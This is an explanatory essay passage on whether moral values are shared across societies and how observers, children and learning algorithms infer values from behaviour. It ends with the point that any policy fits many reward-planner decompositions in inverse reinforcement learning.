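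Such a list contains only names and numbers. A reader can learn from it that people care about those close to them, but not who counts as close or what caring for them involves. Respondents fill in these details from their own lives when they read the portraits, which is partly why one questionnaire can be used with 49 groups.

Respondents supply much of the meaning of questions about religion from their own beliefs. Inglehart and Welzel acknowledge that specific religious beliefs vary immensely, although people for whom religion is important differ from other people in remarkably similar ways everywhere. A devout Catholic in Mexico and a devout Muslim in Indonesia might give the same answers to all ten questions and occupy the same point on the map. A learner would need the kind of detail that ethnographers record to find out what either of them thinks God requires.

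## Do societies agree about which acts are right and wrong?

Anthropologists have recorded what people in hundreds of societies praise and condemn, and many of their accounts are in one archive, the Human Relations Area Files. These accounts are general descriptions of how people live, so moral judgements appear only here and there, but often in more detail than in answers to a questionnaire. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, used the archive to test a theory that, if true, would mean much of morality can be described compactly.

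### Seven rules from game theory

According to the theory, called morality-as-cooperation, morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation, some evolved and some invented. The list of problems comes from game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each person's result depends on what others do. The problems arise in non-zero-sum games, where one player's gain need not be another's loss. Both players can gain if they first solve a problem such as how to avoid a fight or stop cheats from taking advantage.

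Suppose two people want an object worth 10 points, and whoever loses a fight over it loses 30 points. Each has an even chance of winning, so fighting averages (10 − 30)/2 = −10 for each of them. If both accept that whoever had the object first keeps it, the owner gets 10 and the newcomer gets 0. A newcomer who expects the owner to fight has no reason to break the rule, because 0 is better than −10. Respect for prior possession can therefore sustain itself, and Curry and colleagues predict that people everywhere will call it good.

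In this simple game, the opposite rule, that newcomers always take the object, would prevent fights equally well. The mathematics explains why a society would have some rule about possession, but explaining which rule it has requires further facts about people.

Curry and colleagues derive six other rules in a similar way: help your family, help your group, repay favours and injuries, be brave, respect superiors, and divide disputed resources fairly. They predict that no society will consider any of these seven kinds of behaviour bad, except where it interferes with a larger form of cooperation, as loyalty among bank robbers does.

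### The test in 60 societies

Curry and colleagues used an ethnographic archive to study 60 societies chosen at random within six regions of the world. The archive holds at least 1,200 pages on each society, including work by a trained ethnographer who stayed there for more than a year and knew the language. The researchers collected paragraphs that the archive's indexers had labelled "ethics" or "norms" and added others from keyword searches. In total, they gathered 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources, the oldest published in 1704.

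Two of the researchers read every paragraph and noted whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. A third reader, who didn't know the hypothesis, coded the 1,426 paragraphs that the first two had found relevant. The three then resolved all their disagreements through discussion. 761 of the paragraphs yielded 962 observations, of which 961 were positive.

| Rule | Positive observations | Societies with evidence, out of 60 |
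|---|---|---|
| Respect property | 218 | 54 |
| Help your family | 214 | 47 |
| Help your group | 127 | 44 |
| Repay favours and injuries | 151 | 43 |
| Respect superiors | 133 | 35 |
| Be brave | 101 | 32 |
| Divide disputed resources fairly | 17 | 9 |

The one negative observation came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where an ethnographer reported that people admired open theft as a show of dominance. Seven other paragraphs about Chuuk described respect for property as good.

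The archive had evidence for an average of 4.4 of the seven rules per society. Societies with more paragraphs in the archive tended to have evidence for more rules (a correlation of 0.43), so many of the gaps probably reflect what ethnographers happened to write down. Curry and colleagues conclude that they have underestimated how common the rules are. This is plausible, but the evidence for fairness still comes from only nine societies, partly because they counted only divisions that settled or prevented a dispute. The third reader had also counted sharing in general, and agreed with the other two about fairness only slightly more often than chance.

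### What counts as the same rule

The near-perfect score depends partly on how broad the categories are. Under reciprocity, the readers counted both taking revenge for an injury and forgiving someone who apologises. They counted a division as fair if it was equal, impartial or in proportion to effort, although Atari and colleagues found that Americans and Indians disagree about whether a fair bonus is an equal one. For property, the instructions specified not stealing "from your group at least", so a society could forbid theft from neighbours, reward theft from strangers and still count as respecting property. The readers also counted the phrase "property rights" alone in an ethnographer's description as approval.

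The villages that disagreed about borrowing ladders would probably all have passed this test, because their members could agree that people should respect property even if some judged borrowing by the owner's consent, others by urgency and others by the moon. Curry and colleagues acknowledge that societies varied considerably in who could own what, and that some allowed people to own other people.

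In one of four comments published with the study, the psychologist Paul Bloom objected that people also moralise things that have little to do with cooperation, such as sex and the treatment of corpses. He suggested that hitting someone might be a more basic wrong than any of the seven. Curry and colleagues replied that harm is not a separate moral domain, because people condemn assault but approve of punishment and self-defence. They explained parts of sexual morality as rules for cooperating about sex, arguing for example that infidelity breaks an exchange of promises. They accepted that most of these explanations still need testing. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* similarly criticises the theory for neglecting disgust and purity.

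Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban cited the Indian taboo on killing cows as a rule that does nothing for cooperation and has left people hungry. Curry and colleagues answered that people may regard cows as family, as symbols of the group, as deserving gratitude or as signs of wealth. Any of these explanations could be true, but a theory that can explain the taboo in four ways after the fact probably could not have predicted it, so a learner who knew the theory would still have to be told about the taboo.

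The philosopher David Wong doubts that any theory can justify a single correct answer to every conflict between the rules. For example, Confucius said that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, whereas Xunzi, a later Confucian, said that a son should follow righteousness rather than his father. Both would have approved of loyalty to family and respect for property. Curry and colleagues could not measure how societies ranked the rules, but their impression was that family came before the group in some societies and after it in others.

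### Counting words in 256 societies

Reading paragraphs by hand is slow, so Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, built a dictionary of words and phrases for each rule. "Alliance" counts towards group loyalty, for example, and "split the difference" towards fairness. A program then calculated the percentage of words in each paragraph that belonged to each rule. They ran it on 9,653 paragraphs labelled "ethics" from 256 societies, including the original 60.

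The program flagged evidence for family values in 80% of the 256 societies, for group loyalty in 90%, for property in 78% and for fairness in 47%. These figures are too high. In the original 60 societies, the program found fairness in 58%, whereas human readers had found it in 15%. Alfano and colleagues reason that the program makes similar mistakes everywhere, so the true figures for the other 196 societies are probably close to what the human readers found in the 60.

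They also report that the program agreed with the human readers about individual paragraphs roughly 80% of the time. High agreement was easy to reach, because most paragraphs mention none of the rules. Of 2,436 paragraphs, the readers had marked 138 as approving of family loyalty. The program found 110 of these but also flagged 469 others, so fewer than one in five of the paragraphs it flagged were correct. A program that always answered "no" would have agreed with the readers 94% of the time on this rule. Counting words also can't distinguish praise from blame, since "helping your family is good" and "helping your family is bad" get the same score. The larger study is therefore useful mainly for showing that people in most societies talk about these subjects, while the evidence that they approve of them still comes from the first 60 societies.

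Alfano and colleagues found only small differences between regions, which explained at most about 6% of the variation between paragraphs. But single paragraphs vary a lot for reasons unrelated to culture, and some regional averages were far apart. For example, words for heroism made up 0.91% of the European text and 0.27% of the North American text.

Alfano and colleagues read some of the passages themselves and found several apparent counter-examples. The Bedouin were proud of stealing an enemy's cattle, and Greek shepherds admired an animal thief who got away with it. Pashtun adults encouraged children to steal as a sign of self-reliance. Alfano and colleagues see these as cases where two rules conflict and bravery outweighs respect for property. That explanation doesn't obviously work for the !Kung San of southern Africa, who, according to one ethnographer, attach no value to fighting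 and admire healers instead. A defender of the theory could call healing another way to display excellence, but the rule would then be much vaguer than "be brave".

In the Navajo passages, one ethnographer wrote that the Navajo think every debt must be repaid. Another wrote that they have no idea of a moral obligation to return a favour, and quoted a man who thanked him with "you can do it again some day". Both were outsiders writing in English, and a reader of the archive can't tell whether the Navajo disagreed among themselves or one of the ethnographers misunderstood them. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of religion in 15 cultures, lists further weaknesses of research based on such archives, including systematic gaps, unrepresentative samples of cultures and outdated coding schemes. Alfano and colleagues accept that the archive can't show how morals differ within a society, and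 recommend sermons, speeches and people's own stories as better evidence.

### Asking without a list

Both studies looked only for seven rules chosen in advance, so neither could have found others. For a 2018 paper, the anthropologist Benjamin Purzycki and his colleagues instead asked more than 600 people at eight field sites to list what makes a person good or bad. The participants included Hadza foragers in Tanzania, herders in the Siberian republic of Tyva, and villagers in Fiji and Vanuatu.

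Researchers usually score such free lists by how many people mention an item and how early. In a list of five, the first item scores 1, the second 0.8, and so on down to 0.2. An item scores 0 for anyone who leaves it out, and its average score across everyone is its salience. Purzycki and colleagues found that some ideas recurred across sites and others were local. People whose lists mentioned honesty or dishonesty were only slightly more likely to play honestly in an economic game.

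Free lists have their own bias, because people name what comes to mind. Few would think to say that a good person doesn't practise cannibalism, though nearly all would agree. The researchers also needed a similarity metric to decide whether "shares food" and "is generous" were the same answer. So even when the question is theory-free, researchers still make some assumptions when they sort the answers.

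*Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* (2025) examines lists of acts that bring divine punishment, taken from ancient Mesopotamia, Egypt and Israel and from more recent ethnography. AI models drew general categories from the lists, and human judges and other models compared these with existing theories. The study concludes that categories drawn this way are workable. However, such lists may omit many acts that people condemn but don't expect a god to notice.

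### How much intentions matter

Experiments that put the same case to people in different societies can measure how much weight they give to a consideration they all recognise. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, tested whether people everywhere judge deliberate wrongs more harshly than accidental ones. Their 322 participants came from eight small-scale societies, including the Hadza, the Himba of Namibia and the Tsimane of Bolivia, and from two Western communities, Los Angeles and the village of Storozhnitsa in Ukraine.

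Each participant heard four short stories, one each about hitting someone, poisoning a well, stealing a bag and breaking a food taboo. In some versions, the person acted deliberately or had a motive, while in others the person acted by accident or had a reason not to do it. Participants rated how bad the act was, how much punishment it deserved and how it would affect the person's reputation.

Overall, the odds of a judgement one point harsher were five times as high when an act was done on purpose as when it was done by accident. The factor was 20 for theft, 7 for poisoning and 1.5 for the food taboo. Intent mattered most in the two Western communities and had no significant overall effect among the Himba or on the Fijian island of Yasawa. Societies differed most over theft and hardly at all over the food taboo.

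With about 32 people per society, the study could easily have missed a small effect, so its results don't show that the Himba ignore intentions. They also don't show that anyone fails to understand intentions. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* (Astuti and Bloch, 2015) describes how people in Madagascar expect incest to bring disaster even when the couple did not know they were related, and how the whole community has to repair the damage. The same people understand that the couple may not be to blame. According to Astuti and Bloch, they are considering both who is at fault and what society would be like if such things happened.

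*Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* points out that people everywhere judge some acts by their results alone, so societies may differ in how many kinds of case they treat that way. In the region that includes Yasawa, custom discourages people from speculating about others' reasons. A Prosocial World article on this research suggests other possible explanations. An individual's intentions may matter less where whole families answer for their members' acts, and among people who believe in witchcraft, accusing someone of bad intentions can start a cycle of violence.

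In *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015) asked people about wrongs such as battery, theft and bribery. People judged these acts less bad, though still wrong, if they happened far away or long ago, or if a local authority approved of them. The size of these reductions varied from society to society.

### Dividing money

Economic games show what people do when something is at stake. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. If both players cared only about money, the responder would accept any offer above zero, so the proposer would offer almost nothing. Henrich (2000) summarises earlier results from industrial societies, where the most common offer is half, the average is 40–50%, and responders often reject offers below 20%. When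 he ran the game with the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, proposers offered 26% on average and responders rejected only one of 21 offers.

*"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) extended this work to 15 small-scale societies. Pure self-interest did not explain behaviour in any of them. No group's average offer in the ultimatum game fell below a quarter of the stake, but the averages ranged up to about 58%, among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Among the Au and the Gnau of Papua New Guinea, responders often rejected offers of more than half. Accepting a large gift there creates an obligation, so responders may have seen these offers as attempts to gain influence.

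Offers tended to be higher in societies where people traded more in markets and where everyday work depended more on cooperation with people outside the family. An individual's wealth, age and sex did not consistently explain their choices. Henrich and colleagues suggest that people often treated a game like a familiar situation from daily life. For example, Orma herders in Kenya named a game about contributing to a common fund after harambee, the Kenyan custom of collecting money for projects such as schools.

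The results are harder to interpret as measures of a single value because players may have understood the game differently. If a Machiguenga player saw the offer as a windfall and a Gnau player saw it as a gift that created obligations, they might have agreed about what is fair in either situation and still played differently. To predict an offer, a learner would need to know how much people care about fairness and which everyday situation the game reminds them of.

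### Cars and trolleys

The largest experiment on moral judgement across cultures is the Moral Machine, a website that Edmond Awad and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2018. Visitors saw a self-driving car with failed brakes and chose which of two groups it should kill. The groups differed in features such as their size, their members' age, sex and social status, and whether they were crossing legally. The researchers collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

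The strongest preferences were for saving people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Countries varied in how strong these preferences were, and fell into three clusters. The Western cluster included North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster included Japan and several Muslim countries, and the Southern cluster was mostly Latin American. The preference for saving the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster. In the Southern cluster, the preference for saving people over pets was weaker, and the preferences for saving women and physically fit people were stronger.

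The design limits what we can conclude from these preferences. Visitors had to choose one group, so someone who thought age was irrelevant could show this only by choosing inconsistently. The researchers also chose the features, as Guarini did for his network, so the results don't show whether people elsewhere would have asked about something else, such as whether anyone in the road was a relative.

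The website also offered three older dilemmas about a runaway trolley that will kill five people. In Switch, a bystander can divert it to a track where it will kill one person. In Loop, the side track leads back to the five, but the one person's body would stop the trolley. In Footbridge, the bystander has to push a large man in front of the trolley. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed answers from 70,000 people. Averaged across countries, 81% would sacrifice one person in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries.

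The share of people who accepted each sacrifice varied considerably between countries, with China and Japan among the lowest. In the countries with the largest samples, the gap between Switch and Loop was similar, but the gap between Loop and Footbridge varied. Acceptance was higher in countries with more relational mobility, where people can easily form new relationships and leave old ones. The correlation for Switch was 0.67 across 23 countries, so knowing a country's relational mobility would reduce the typical error in guessing its acceptance rate by about a quarter. Awad and colleagues suggest that a willingness to sacrifice someone makes a person look untrustworthy, which matters more where friends are hard to replace.

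About a third of the participants were young, college-educated men, and all had found the website themselves, so they may be more alike than their countries are. But the order has held up in other samples. The review *Beyond Trolleyology* reports that Bago and colleagues found a stronger preference for the sacrifice in Switch than in Footbridge in all 45 countries they studied. It also reports that people in the remote Yalimo valley in Papua were less inclined than Canadians to favour the greater good. *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports that horticulturalists in Nicaragua, by contrast, were very willing to accept sacrifices for the greater good. So living in a small-scale society does not by itself determine how much weight people give to the number of lives saved.

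### Weights, scope and exceptions

The same few considerations recur in nearly all this work: kinship, loyalty, debts, property, harm, intentions and the number of people affected. Societies differ in how much weight they give each one, whom they apply it to and when they let other considerations override it. A rough count for the seven rules of morality-as-cooperation shows how much of the description length comes from the shared list and how much from the local details.

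Recording that people approve of the seven behaviours takes seven yes/no answers, or seven bits, which are the same for every society. Each society also needs a ranking of the rules for cases where they conflict. Seven rules can be ordered in 5,040 ways, so a ranking takes about 12 bits, or 740 for 60 societies. Suppose also that a rule might cover any of ten kinds of people, such as cousins, guests, strangers and enemies. Recording which rules protect which people then takes 70 yes/no answers per society, or 4,200 bits for all 60. On these assumptions, the shared list is seven of nearly 5,000 bits.

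This calculation exaggerates the difference because it treats each society's answers as unrelated to other societies' answers. Most societies probably protect cousins more than enemies, for example. If a learner could guess 95% of the answers about scope from such regularities, recording which guesses were wrong would take about 1,200 bits instead of 4,200. That is still far more than seven, and the total excludes exceptions such as accidents, emergencies and permission from a chief.

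The seven bits are also enough only for a reader who already knows what bravery and property are. Definitions of these words might be very long, and could be the longest part of the description of a single society. But a writer who covers many societies needs to define the shared part of each word only once, and must add separate weights, scope and exceptions for each society. Nobody has measured these lengths with real data, but for a reader who already understands the words, most of the description almost certainly consists of local details.

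The details might still be compressible if they follow from how people live. Curry and colleagues predict that societies will give more weight to the kinds of cooperation they depend on most, but neither of the archive studies tested this. The links between markets and generous offers, and between relational mobility and trolley answers, are early evidence of a similar pattern. If there are many strong links like these, someone who knew how people in a society traded, married and made friends could work out many of its moral priorities.

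## How do people infer what others value from so little?

People form ideas about what a stranger values after watching a choice or two, though they seldom know how the stranger behaves in other parts of life. If a man walks past one bakery and crosses a busy road in the rain to reach another, onlookers conclude that he much prefers the second. This is folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining and predicting behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires.

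### Desires as a short description of behaviour

In *Real Patterns*, Daniel Dennett (1991) defends folk psychology as a form of compression. He starts with a picture of 900 dots in which runs of ten black dots alternate with runs of ten white ones. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. "Ten black, ten white, and so on" is much shorter, and it is still useful if some dots are the wrong colour, because a list of exceptions can correct it. An efficient list of exceptions takes about 73 bits if a random 1% of the dots are wrong, about 730 if 25% are wrong, and all 900 if half are wrong, at which point the pattern saves no bits. Dennett calls a pattern real if some description of the data is shorter than the complete list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

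He argues that beliefs and desires are real by this standard. Anyone can predict that a person will duck when someone throws a brick at them, but nobody could do so by tracing the light from the brick to the eye and the signals from the eye to the muscles.

Dennett's most extreme example comes from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. In principle, someone could build a chess-playing computer out of about ten trillion of these cells. An observer could use the rule to predict every cell perfectly, but would have to calculate trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. If the observer instead recognized that the computer was playing chess and trying to win, they could work out its likely next move in their head, which saves computing time as well as bits.

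Simple descriptions lead to some errors in prediction. Dennett estimates that assuming a chess player wants to win usually rules out only about 90% of the legal moves, which leaves three if there are 30. Whether a simple description with many errors is better than a longer one with fewer depends on how serious the errors are and how much effort the observer can spare. Gładziejewski (2025) connects this idea to research on the brain in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, and argues that people learn about the world by extracting such patterns from what they see and hear.

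### Could the theory be false?

Paul Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, argues that folk psychology is a theory, and probably a false one. One of its laws, as he reconstructs it, is that people who want something and believe a certain act would bring it about will perform that act if they can, unless they have conflicting desires or prefer another way. He admits that such laws predict behaviour remarkably well, but argues that they explain almost nothing about sleep, memory, mental illness or how infants learn, have hardly improved since Sophocles, and don't fit with what biologists and neuroscientists have discovered.

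Churchland compares folk psychology to alchemy. Alchemists explained the shininess of metals by a spirit called mercury. Their theory gave some order to what they could do in the workshop, but chemists still discarded it. An alchemist could have saved the theory by redefining the spirit as whatever state makes a substance shine and melt. Churchland suspects that philosophers do the same when they defend beliefs and desires as abstract states that need not match anything in particular in the brain.

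Dennett accepts that a complete account of the brain would predict details that folk psychology misses. But that account would be barely shorter than the full list of dots, and few people would trade a quick method for one they could never finish applying. He doesn't rule out a description that is both more accurate and easy to use, but he offers to bet against anyone who expects one.

This reply doesn't answer Churchland's complaints about sleep and memory, but a method for inferring values only has to predict choices. Dennett himself raises a more serious difficulty. He imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella differently. Both predict her behaviour well over many years, but Brown expects her to kill herself and Jones does not. Even if Brown turns out to be right, Jones may have been right just as often on other occasions. Dennett thinks there might then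 be no further fact about which beliefs and desires Ella really had. Two short descriptions of someone's values could therefore be equally good overall but give different predictions in the most important case.

### Working backwards from a choice

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, propose a way that observers could find these patterns. A planner starts from a goal and works out what to do. An observer can run the same process in reverse, by asking which goals would have made the observed actions a sensible plan. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, develop this into a general account of how people understand one another. They propose that even young children assume that people choose whatever brings the most reward for the least cost:

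net reward = reward of the outcome − cost of the action

People misjudge and get distracted, so the observer expects them to choose the better option only most of the time. In the model, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(net reward / κ), where a larger κ means more random choices. The observer then applies Bayes' rule, so the probability of a hypothesis after a choice is proportional to its probability beforehand times the probability of that choice if the hypothesis is true.

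Suppose someone can take fruit A from a high shelf or fruit B from a low one, and reaching A takes 2 more units of effort. The observer considers two hypotheses equally likely: A is worth 4 units to this person and B is worth 1, or the reverse. With κ = 1, the probabilities are as follows.

| | A worth 4, B worth 1 | A worth 1, B worth 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Net reward of A | 4 − 2 = 2 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
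| Net reward of B | 1 | 4 |
| Chance of choosing A | 73.1% | 0.7% |
| Chance of choosing B | 26.9% | 99.3% |

If the person climbs up for A, the probability of the first hypothesis rises from 50% to 0.731 / (0.731 + 0.007), or about 99%. If the person takes B, the probability of the second hypothesis rises only to 0.993 / (0.993 + 0.269), or about 79%, because someone who prefers A might still not bother to climb. The observer would have to see the person take B four times to be as confident as after one choice of A. If both fruits were equally easy to reach, either choice would raise the probability of the matching hypothesis to about 95%. An observer can thus learn a lot from a single choice if the person gave something up to make it.

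The result depends on what the observer assumes. An observer who thought that people choose much more haphazardly, with κ = 5, would be only 67% sure of the first hypothesis after seeing the person take A. A third hypothesis could also be that the person enjoys climbing and doesn't care about fruit. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues acknowledge that the same behaviour usually has several such explanations. They suggest that people start by assuming that actions are costly and outcomes rewarding, and consider other explanations only when this assumption doesn't account for the behaviour. The observer can't get that assumption from the choice itself, and there is a proof that inferring values from behaviour always requires some assumption of this sort.

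### Do people reason this way?

Baker and colleagues tested inverse planning with animations of a dot moving through a simple maze. They told participants, drawn from an MIT volunteer pool, that the dot was an intelligent alien. In the first experiment, 16 people saw part of its path and rated how likely each of three marked places was to be its goal. In the second, another 16 saw a longer path and judged where the alien had been heading at an earlier moment. In the third, 23 people watched complete journeys and predicted which of two routes the alien would take from a new starting point.

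The researchers compared these judgements with three planning models and a simple rule based only on the alien's latest step. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average answers.

| Assumption about the alien | Present goal | Earlier goal | Future route |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Its goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
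| It may visit another place on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| It is heading where it last stepped | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The simple rule did almost as well as the best planning model in the first experiment, so most of those judgements didn't require inverse planning. But the simple rule did not predict what participants inferred when the latest step was ambiguous. For example, if the alien walked around a wall that had a gap in it, participants inferred that it was not going to the place straight through the gap, because going through the gap would have been shorter.

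The third experiment is the most relevant to learning values, because participants had to apply what they had learned to a new situation. If the alien made the same detour from several starting points, participants expected it to do so again. However, no single model was best in all three experiments. People seem to make different assumptions about goals depending on the question, and Baker and colleagues had to work out afterwards which assumptions fitted best. They also told participants that the alien was intelligent, and in the first two experiments they marked its possible goals, whereas an observer in ordinary life has to work these things out.

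Other experiments tested whether people can infer both how hard an action is for an agent and how much the agent wants the reward. In one, participants watched an agent cross two kinds of terrain and decide whether to pick up packages on the way. To explain its route, they had to judge both which terrain was harder to cross and which package it wanted more. A conference paper also titled *The naïve utility calculus* reports that a model inferring both matched people's judgements better than one inferring only goals.

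### Children and infants

Before they start school, children take effort into account when they judge what others value. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues describe an experiment in which a puppet took crackers when crackers and cookies were equally close, but took cookies when those were closer. Although the puppet had chosen each once, five-year-olds said that it preferred crackers. In another experiment, two-year-olds watched one puppet start a musical toy on the first try and another start it only after several tries. When both puppets later refused to help someone with the toy, the children judged the less skilled one to be nicer. Helping would have taken that puppet more effort, so its refusal was weaker evidence that it didn't care.

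In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017) looked for the same reasoning in 80 infants. In the first of three experiments, 24 infants watched an animated character jump a low barrier to reach one figure but refuse to jump a medium one. To reach a second figure, the character jumped the medium barrier but refused a high one. It approached each figure equally often but worked harder for the second. The infants then saw it choose between the two figures with no barrier in the way. The second experiment showed another 24 infants ramps instead of barriers, and the third showed 32 infants gaps of different widths.

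Across the three experiments, infants looked for an average of 27.0 seconds when the character chose the figure it had worked less hard for, and 21.6 seconds when it chose the other. Psychologists usually take longer looking as a sign of surprise, so the infants seem to have expected the character to prefer the figure it had worked harder for. Because the result held for barriers, ramps and gaps, Liu and colleagues conclude that infants have a general idea of effort and don't just respond to height or distance.

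The effect is modest, and the result with ramps is less secure than the rest. In *What's worth the effort* (2017), a conference version of the first two experiments, infants who watched ramps looked longer at the surprising choice only if they saw it first. Those who saw the expected choice first looked at each for about 35 seconds.

Researchers have also claimed that infants evaluate the actions they see. In a 2007 study, Hamlin and colleagues found that infants preferred a character who helped another climb a hill to one who pushed it back. *Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers* (2025) reports an attempt to repeat this in 37 laboratories on five continents. The researchers tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months and could use the data from 567. Of these, 49.34% preferred the helper, about what one would expect by chance. Infants may therefore learn what others want well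 before they approve of anyone for helping, though failing to reach for the helper more often doesn't prove that they saw no difference between the characters.

### Learning moral weights

We can infer moral values in the same way if an agent's rewards include what happens to other people. Someone who spends an afternoon repairing a cousin's roof shows that the cousin's comfort is worth at least an afternoon to them. In *Learning a Commonsense Moral Theory* (2017), Max Kleiman-Weiner, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum modelled how a child could learn from such examples. The child works out how much weight the adults around it give to the welfare of relatives, group members and strangers. Because the weights are for kinds of relationship, not particular people, the child can apply them to people it has never met. The child then adjusts its own weights towards those of the people it cares about,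 while trying to keep them consistent with its own attachments.

The model greatly reduces how much a child must learn from limited evidence. In a village of 20 people, there are 380 ordered pairs in which one person could care about the other, but the child needs only a few weights to cover them. The simulations show that children could learn morality this way, but not that they do.

A learner can save more evidence by using what it knows about a person's group. Suppose it wants to predict how often someone will save a younger person over an older one, and estimates the chance as

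(a + y) / (a + b + n)

where the person has saved the young in y out of n cases so far, and a and b express what the learner expected beforehand. A learner with no idea can set both a and b to 1. If the person's first answer is to save the old, the estimate falls from 50% to 33%. Now suppose that the learner has already studied many people from the same group, who on average save the young 90% of the time. If they are all fairly similar (a = 9, b = 1), one contrary answer lowers the estimate only from 90% to 82%. If most of them nearly always save the young and a few nearly always save the old (a = 0.9, b = 0.1), the same answer lowers it to 45%. The group's average is the same in both cases, but how much it tells the learner about one member depends on how alike the members are.

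A hierarchical statistical model estimates individuals and their group together. Richard Kim and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, applied one to answers from the Moral Machine, the website about self-driving cars. They described the characters on the road by more abstract features, such as age, and gave each visitor a weight for each feature. Each person's weights varied around those of their group. Kim and colleagues found that they could infer a useful description of a person's values from a few answers, because the model also used other people's answers.

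This method works best for typical members of a group. When someone has unusual values, the learner needs more evidence to overcome prior expectations, and until then the person may seem more conventional than they are. The method also requires someone to decide who belongs to which group and which features to include.

### Is the method the same everywhere?

Nearly all the participants in the studies of inverse planning lived in Western countries, where people talk a great deal about what others think and want. Angeline Lillard (1998), in *Ethnopsychologies*, reviewed evidence from other cultures and concluded that explaining behaviour by thoughts and desires is less universal than psychologists had assumed. In some places, people more often mention the situation, social relationships or outside forces such as spirits. Joan Miller, for example, found in 1984 that American adults often explained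 an acquaintance's behaviour by the person's character, whereas Hindu adults in India more often mentioned the circumstances.

In parts of the Pacific, people say that nobody can know what someone else is thinking, and they consider it rude to guess aloud. The anthropologists Joel Robbins and Alan Rumsey collected studies of this attitude in 2008. The attitude may be one reason why people in some of these places give less weight to intentions in moral judgements.

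People who avoid talking about others' minds may still keep track of what others think. In *Early False-Belief Understanding in Traditional Non-Western Societies*, H. Clark Barrett, Tanya Broesch and colleagues (2013) used where young children looked, and other reactions, to test whether children in China, Ecuador and Fiji expected someone to act on a mistaken belief. The results resembled those from Western children, even on the Fijian island of Yasawa, where adults rarely speculate about others' reasons. Other researchers have not always replicated the results of such tests, so the question remains open.

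Even if people everywhere assume that others weigh rewards against costs, they need local knowledge to recognise the costs. Suppose fruit B, on the low shelf, is reserved for the village elders, and the offence caused by taking it has a cost of 6. A visitor who doesn't know this sees someone climb up for A and is 99% sure that they prefer it. A villager who makes the same calculation with the extra cost is only 58% sure, because most people would leave B alone whichever fruit they preferred. The visitor has reasoned correctly from what they know, and watching more people climb for A would only increase their confidence. Similarly, an observer who didn't know that large gifts create obligations among the Au and the Gnau of Papua New Guinea might conclude that people there who reject generous offers dislike money.

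Jara-Ettinger and colleagues note that people largely agree about what is pleasant and what is tiring, which helps observers choose between explanations of someone's behaviour. Neighbours agree about much more, including who owns what, who is related to whom and what would offend people. They can learn a lot from one choice because they have spent years acquiring the background knowledge they use to interpret it.

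## Can values be recovered from behaviour alone?

The villager who watched someone climb for the fruit on the high shelf judged the choice correctly because they knew about the elders. An observer without that knowledge might hope to make up for it by watching for longer. Suppose an observer has watched a woman called Marta for so long that they know what she would do in every possible situation. Computer scientists call a complete rule of this kind a policy. The observer now wants to split Marta's policy into a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives each act in each situation a number for how much Marta wants it. The planner turns those wants into behaviour, including any biases and mistakes.

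Machine-learning researchers call this problem inverse reinforcement learning, and economists have their own methods for it. Rawat and Rust (2026) report in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that both fields assume people try to maximise their expected reward. This assumption largely fixes the planner, meaning how people turn their values into actions, in advance. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) asked in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* what an observer could learn without this assumption.

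### Five explanations of one cake

Marta resolves every morning to diet and eats cake every evening. At least five combinations of wants and planner would make her do this.

| | What Marta wants | How her wants lead to acts | What would help her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak will | To lose weight and, less strongly, to taste cake | She plans well but overvalues whatever is in front of her | Keeping cake out of the house |
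| Fixed habits | Nothing | She resolves and eats cake whatever she wants | Nothing |
| Perfect pursuit | To resolve every morning and eat cake every evening | She always does what she wants most | Leaving her alone |
| Perfect avoidance | Not to resolve and not to eat cake | She always does what she wants least | Stopping her from doing either |
| Reversed weak will | To gain weight and, less strongly, to avoid the taste of cake | As in weak will, but she aims at the opposite of what she wants | Fattening her on something else |

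All five produce the same policy, so they predict the same behaviour from Marta in every situation, including those nobody has observed yet, but they imply different things about what would help her.

Mindermann and Armstrong call fixed habits, perfect pursuit and perfect avoidance degenerate explanations. Anyone can construct them for any policy. For perfect pursuit, the reward function gives 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else, and the planner picks the highest-scoring act. For perfect avoidance, the reward function gives −1 to whatever the person does, and the planner picks the lowest-scoring act.

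Any reward function can be made to fit any policy by choosing a suitable planner. Suppose someone suggests that Marta wants only to own a lighthouse. This is consistent with everything she does if her planner ignores its reward function and always outputs her actual behaviour. The same argument works for anything else she might be said to want.

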